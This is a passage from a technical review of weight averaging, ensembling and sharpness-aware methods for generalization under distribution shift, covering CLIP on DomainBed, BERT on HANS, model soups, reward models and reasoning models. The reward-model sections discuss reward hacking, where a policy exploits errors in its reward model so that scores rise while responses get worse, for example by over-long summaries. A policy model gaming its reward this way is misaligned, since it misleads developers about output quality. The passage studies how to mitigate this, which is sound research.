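To see where the methods help, Teterwak and colleagues split the test images by how well CLIP had learned them before any fine-tuning. They measured this by the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and its correct label, and counted images with a similarity of at least 0.21 as well aligned. They dropped images below 0.15, which were often mislabeled, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as text.

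| Method | Well-aligned images (%) | Poorly aligned images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| SAGM | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 |
| SMA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with SMA | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The SMA gains 8.7 points over ERM on the well-aligned images and 6.0 on the others. When added to MIRO, it gains 2.4 points on the well-aligned images and 4.8 on the poorly aligned ones. Averaging therefore does more than preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining. SAGM, which searches for flat minima without averaging, gains nothing on the poorly aligned images. But the alignment score measures how well CLIP learned an image, not whether its pretraining data included similar ones, so the split doesn't separate contaminated images from clean ones.

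Better evidence comes from models whose pretraining leaks less information about the test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that even ImageNet's labels leak such information. On Office-Home, training only the final layer of a ResNet-50 gave 67.9% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the accuracy on the unseen domain must therefore have come from ImageNet rather than the training domains. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet images without labels, training the final layer gave only 43.4% and full fine-tuning gave 57.3%.

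Yu and colleagues then reran ten algorithms starting from weights pretrained without labels. They replaced Terra Incognita, whose results fluctuate, with NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 classes in settings such as grass, water and dim light. On the two largest datasets, they tested every trained model on two unseen domains, which makes it harder to tune a method to one of them. SWAD ranked first with both a ResNet-50, where it averaged 69.0% to ERM's 65.7%, and a vision transformer, where it averaged 73.8% to ERM's 71.8%. Fishr, which had ranked third under the old protocol, fell below ERM in the ResNet-50 comparison.

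SWAD also ranked first when Yu and colleagues trained networks from random weights on DomainNet and NICO++. These networks have no pretrained features, so preserving pretrained features can't be the only reason averaging helps. All the reruns used a decaying learning rate for both ERM and SWAD.

More recent papers question whether the benchmark is still hard enough. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that existing datasets have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites the evidence of contamination and suggests that relying on pretrained weights may be a poor way to generalize to truly new domains.

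### Satellite images and medical data

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, and its data is less like the pictures on the web. Teterwak and colleagues tried ERM++ on two of these datasets, one of satellite images and one of tissue slides that may contain tumors, and found no copies of either in the web collection. Starting from CLIP instead of an ImageNet ResNet-50 raised accuracy on Office-Home from 74.7% to 85.9% but made almost no difference on the satellite images, where the scores were 48.2% and 48.1%. DINOv2 reached 54.8% on the satellite images. On the tissue slides, the ResNet-50 scored 89.4%, CLIP 93.7% and DINOv2 95.9%.

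These scores support the suspicion that CLIP's advantage on DomainBed depends partly on familiar images. They don't show what averaging contributes, because Teterwak and colleagues didn't test a version without it on WILDS. WiSE-FT provides more direct evidence, because it improved results on the WILDS datasets of satellite images and wildlife photographs. But WiSE-FT includes the original CLIP model in its average, so its success doesn't guarantee that SWAD or the SMA would do as well.

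*Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) extends testing to 49 domains in eight datasets, two of them medical. It merges CLIP models fine-tuned on different training domains, which is harder than averaging models trained on the same data. Teterwak and colleagues trained one network on all the domains, then continued training a separate copy on each domain and averaged the copies. The averaged model beat ERM by two points. Averaging checkpoints from a single run on the pooled data scored another two points higher, perhaps because each domain alone has too few images.

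## Weight averaging and ensembles in fine-tuned language models

Text classifiers can vary far more between runs than their in-domain scores suggest. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI (MNLI), where the task is to classify how one sentence relates to another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

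The models differed widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other made only from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On the pairs that expose this shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. On those that only swapped subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. HANS therefore tests real shift, though mainly correlation shift.

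Averaging can reduce the variation between runs, but it might do so by making the predictions consistently wrong. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of labeling a swapped pair correctly, independently of the others. A majority vote of 100 such models would almost never be right, and averaging their probabilities would help only if the correct minority were much more confident than the rest. Even on MNLI, all 100 models got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong. These make up about a third of a typical model's errors, and an ensemble could correct few of them.

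### Barriers between BERT models

Averaging the weights of these models may also raise the loss. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* interpolated between the weights of the five MNLI models that scored best on the shared-word pairs and the five that scored worst. The MNLI loss stayed low between models in the same group but rose between models from different groups.

The paper sorts the models into groups using a convexity gap, which it defines as the largest loss barrier on any segment of the line between two models. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on the line are 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier between the two ends is zero because no point between them has a higher loss. But the middle point is 0.15 above the points on either side, so the convexity gap is 0.15 and the line crosses two separate valleys.

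Grouping the models by this gap gave two clusters. Models in the larger cluster used sentence structure, while those in the smaller, word-matching cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy much better than its sharpness did. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, further training moved models near the center of the word-matching cluster deeper into it.

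Interpolating between two models that both relied on shared words lowered their loss on HANS considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their accuracy. Each run also started from a different random classifier. Doing this lowered the accuracy of DiWA's weight averages on images, so a shared classifier might have made the BERT models easier to average.

There may also be more direct remedies, such as using larger models or training for longer. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) studies the same shortcut on HANS, paraphrases and reading comprehension, and finds that both improve generalization.

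### Soups of text classifiers

Wortsman and colleagues tried greedy soups on four small text tasks: recognizing paraphrases (MRPC), recognizing whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), judging grammar (CoLA) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). For each task, they fine-tuned 32 copies each of the language models BERT and T5, with random learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and seeds. The table gives each task's usual score, multiplied by 100.

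| Model | Method | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Best single model | 88.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 92.5 |
| BERT | Greedy soup | 88.3 | 61.7 | 59.1 | 93.0 |
| T5 | Best single model | 91.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 94.6 |
| T5 | Greedy soup | 92.4 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 94.7 |

The average gain is 0.3 points for BERT and 0.7 for T5. (The paper lists T5's gain on CoLA as 0.4, although the two scores differ by 1.4. If 0.4 is right, T5's average gain is 0.5.) On images, the greedy soup of small CLIP models gained about 0.7 points on ImageNet, so the in-domain gains are similar in size. But the text results are much less certain. RTE has only 277 validation examples, and each model's gain there amounts to two more correct answers.

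On images, the same CLIP soup gained more under distribution shift, about three points. The text experiments include no shifted test set, so they don't show whether this benefit carries over to text. Wortsman and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

### Why a reward model's inputs drift

Better evidence about shift comes from reward models, which developers use to train chatbots and other text generators. A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and gives the response a score $r(x,y)$. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another AI model has marked one, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. Training minimizes

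$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the better response scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the text generator, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, which came from other models or earlier versions of the policy. This shift is more damaging than the one from photographs to sketches, because training steers the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly. This often leads to reward hacking, where scores keep rising while the responses get worse. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, which limits the shift but also limits how much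 the policy can improve.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) applied DiWA's recipe to reward models. The runs usually start from the same fine-tuned language model. In one variant, they start from different checkpoints of that model's fine-tuning, which makes them more varied while they still share their pretraining.

The task was to score summaries of Reddit posts. Versions of GPT-3 generated the training summaries, while several PaLM models, some only pretrained and others also fine-tuned, generated the 92,000 test pairs. This tests domain shift because the source of the summaries changed but the task did not. A larger PaLM model, not people, supplied the preference labels.

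On the shifted pairs, averaging the weights of two reward models gave a model that was more accurate than the two were on average, and about as accurate as their ensemble. The gains were small, with all the models and their averages scoring about 76%, within a point of one another.

Averaging two checkpoints from one run, saved at steps 8,000 and 10,000, worked less well than averaging two separate runs. Ramé and colleagues explain that early checkpoints are too inaccurate and late ones too similar. This is consistent with the variance explanation, but it provides little evidence about methods like SWAD that average weights from thousands of steps.

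### Noisy preference labels

Many labels in preference data are doubtful because people often disagree about which response is better. In one well-known chatbot dataset, raters agreed only 72.6% of the time. To study the effect of this noise, Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs and compared weight averages with ensembles of the same two models.

A high score on the swapped pairs means that a model has memorized wrong labels. Weight averages scored up to about six points lower than ensembles on these pairs and slightly lower on the correctly labeled training pairs, so they memorized less. They also generalized better, scoring about the same or better on new pairs from the same source and up to about two points higher on the shifted pairs.

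To explain the difference, they use a simplified network in which each run either learns a feature or misses it. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a run learns feature $j$, $z_j$ the vector for that feature, and $y$ the correct label, 1 or −1. With infinitely many runs, the two outputs approach

$$f_{\text{ens}}= y\sum_j p_j\|z_j\|^2,\qquad f_{\text{wa}}= y\sum_j p_j^2\|z_j\|^2.$$

The square appears because a feature has to pass through two layers, one that extracts it and one that uses it. In an ensemble, each run that has learned the feature keeps both parts at full size. Weight averaging shrinks each part to a fraction $p_j$ of its size, so their product shrinks to $p_j^2$. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another of the same strength, the ratio of their contributions is 9 to 1 in the ensemble and 81 to 1 in the weight average.

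This gives a possible reason why weight averages sometimes beat ensembles under shift, which variance reduction does not explain. Features that only a few runs learn are often accidents of the training data, such as details that help fit a wrong label. But a rare feature can also be the right one, and if only a minority of BERT runs learned to use word order, weight averaging would suppress that ability more than an ensemble would. Neither method reduces a feature that every run learns, because it has $p_j=1$. Ramé and colleagues warn that if all the reward models favor long summaries, their average probably will too.

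### Effects on the trained policy

Averaging the reward models improved reinforcement learning much more than it improved accuracy. The policy trained for 3,500 steps with the average of six models won 79.4% of comparisons with the policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. It won 99.8% of comparisons with the starting policy. A larger reward model, not used in training, scored the policy's quality throughout each run. These scores rose at first and then collapsed, but the collapse came later when the reward model used for training was an average. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak score.

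The policy can exploit any error in the reward model thousands of times, so a small gain in the reward model's accuracy could have a large effect. But the same PaLM model that labeled the training data also judged the head-to-head comparisons. The win rates measure agreement with that model's preferences, and people might have judged differently.

Ramé and colleagues also used the shifted data for model selection. They ranked ten reward models by accuracy on the shifted pairs and averaged the best ones, which is oracle selection in DomainBed's terms. They chose the best single model in the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how well averaging works without data from the new source.

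The comparison with ensembles is even more limited, because the ensemble was kept to two members to save computation. A weight average of the same two models did better than this ensemble, both in reinforcement learning and when the reward model picked the best of several summaries. An ensemble of six might have matched the weight average.

### Ensembles of reward models share some errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested larger ensembles with more varied members. At each of three sizes, they pretrained T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, and writing summaries that agree with the source text.

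The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new data from the training distribution. On summaries, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 points for the smallest models. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored the choice too high, apparently because they shared some of the first model's errors. Larger models had the same problem. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

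A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses, so a model that scores them 5 and 4 represents the same preference as one that scores them 1 and 0. If an ensemble takes the median or minimum of such models' scores, the result could depend mostly on these arbitrary offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centered near zero.

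They then combined five reward models by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last of these penalizes disagreement between the models. For example, a response that scores 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 has a higher mean (2.4) than one that scores 2 from all five models. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the first response to 0.44 and leaves the second at 2, so the second ranks higher.

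Ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models, and they did better when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Weight averaging works only on models that share pretraining, so it can't use the variety that helped most here.

Even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately, they all shared some errors. Policies trained for factual agreement wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Policies trained for helpfulness overused certain answer formats. If all five models overrate a long answer by two points, their mean and median are also two points too high, and there is no disagreement to penalize. Ensembles had the same limit on Colored MNIST, but here reinforcement learning also trains the policy to exploit the shared error.

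### Adapters

Fine-tuning with small adapters reduces the memory an ensemble needs. A low-rank adapter keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin learned matrices, giving $W+BA$, so several adapters can share one copy of the large network. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a merged reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles of such adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers. Those ensembles average predictions, so the comparison does not test averaging the adapters' weights.

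Averaging the adapter matrices $B$ and $A$ separately can also give the wrong weight update, because the mean of the products $BA$ generally differs from the product of the mean matrices. For example, if each matrix is a single number, adapters with $B=A=1$ and $B=A=-1$ both add 1 to the weight. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives zero for each, so the merged adapter adds nothing, whereas averaging the two products gives the correct update of 1.

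### Early and late checkpoints of reasoning models

Models that solve math problems often get several attempts, and fine-tuning can make those attempts too similar. If a model solves a problem with probability $\rho$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called Pass@$k$, is

$$1-(1-\rho)^k.$$

If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and a second model always solves one and never solves the other, both have an average Pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first model reaches 94% and the second model stays at 50%.

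Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that during supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, Pass@1 kept improving while Pass@$k$ for larger $k$ peaked early and then fell. Their remedy, a version of WiSE-FT, equally averages the parameters of a late checkpoint and an early one, usually from the end of the first epoch. The averaged model matched or improved on the late checkpoint's Pass@1 and recovered almost all of the lost Pass@$k$.

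They also prove a limit on the average Pass@$k$ over a test set:

$$\mathbb E[\text{Pass@}k]\le 1-\big(b^2+v\big)^{k/2}.$$

Here $b$ is the mean error rate and $v$ is the variance of $\rho$ across test problems. Dang and colleagues call these bias and variance, but the variance in the explanation of the DomainBed gains is between training runs. For the two models above, $b$ is 0.5, while $v$ is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With four attempts, the limits are 94% and 75%.

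Averaging checkpoints lowered both $b$ and $v$. Sampling at a higher temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers, lowered $v$ but raised $b$. Stopping fine-tuning early involved a similar trade-off, so averaging has a benefit that shorter training does not. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the averaged version of Gemma-2-2B scored 5 to 7% higher than the late checkpoint when another model or a majority vote chose among many answers. Reinforcement learning that started from the average also reached higher accuracy with less data.

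Most of these experiments involve no domain shift, because the models were trained on rephrased questions from the same sources as the test problems. Dang and colleagues call one test out-of-distribution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad collection of math, science and coding questions and tested it on AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 problems. Averaging the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 5 again improved both Pass@1 and Pass@$k$. But the training data included math, so the competition is better described as a new and harder benchmark than as an unseen domain.

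The same caution applies to the gains that Huang and colleagues got from averaging checkpoints during continued pretraining, which also came from ordinary benchmarks.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, apply the idea behind SAM to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They modify GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

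$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the other three get −1, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO then makes the tokens (pieces of words) in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

The new version gives each token a weight that rises with the model's confidence in it. This reduces the influence of low-probability tokens, which tend to produce large gradients. The justification is that, under SAM's linear approximation, the loss rises by at most about $\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$ within a distance $\rho$ of the model's weights, so a smaller gradient should mean less sharpness. Unlike SAM, the method takes no uphill step and needs no second gradient.

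In the reported results, Qwen2.5-3B's score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 0.42 to 0.63, and average exact-match accuracy on questions that require using tools rose from 13.8% to 27.3%. Math scores rose by 2.7 to 6.0% on average. Gradient norms were also smoother during training, but this is weak evidence of flatter minima because the token weights are designed to smooth them. The approximation also doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones, since the gradient is zero at the minimum of both $w^2$ and $100w^2$.

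The theory behind these benchmark gains doesn't cover a change of domain. An earlier step in the derivation includes terms for the difference between the model's sampled answers and ideal ones, but Le and colleagues drop them before introducing sharpness. The remaining bound is for new samples from the training distribution, and it grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to training samples. With three billion weights and 100,000 samples, that factor alone is about 173, so the bound has the same weakness as SWAD's. The higher scores could instead come from ignoring noisy updates on unlikely tokens, which would help whether or not the final model was flat.
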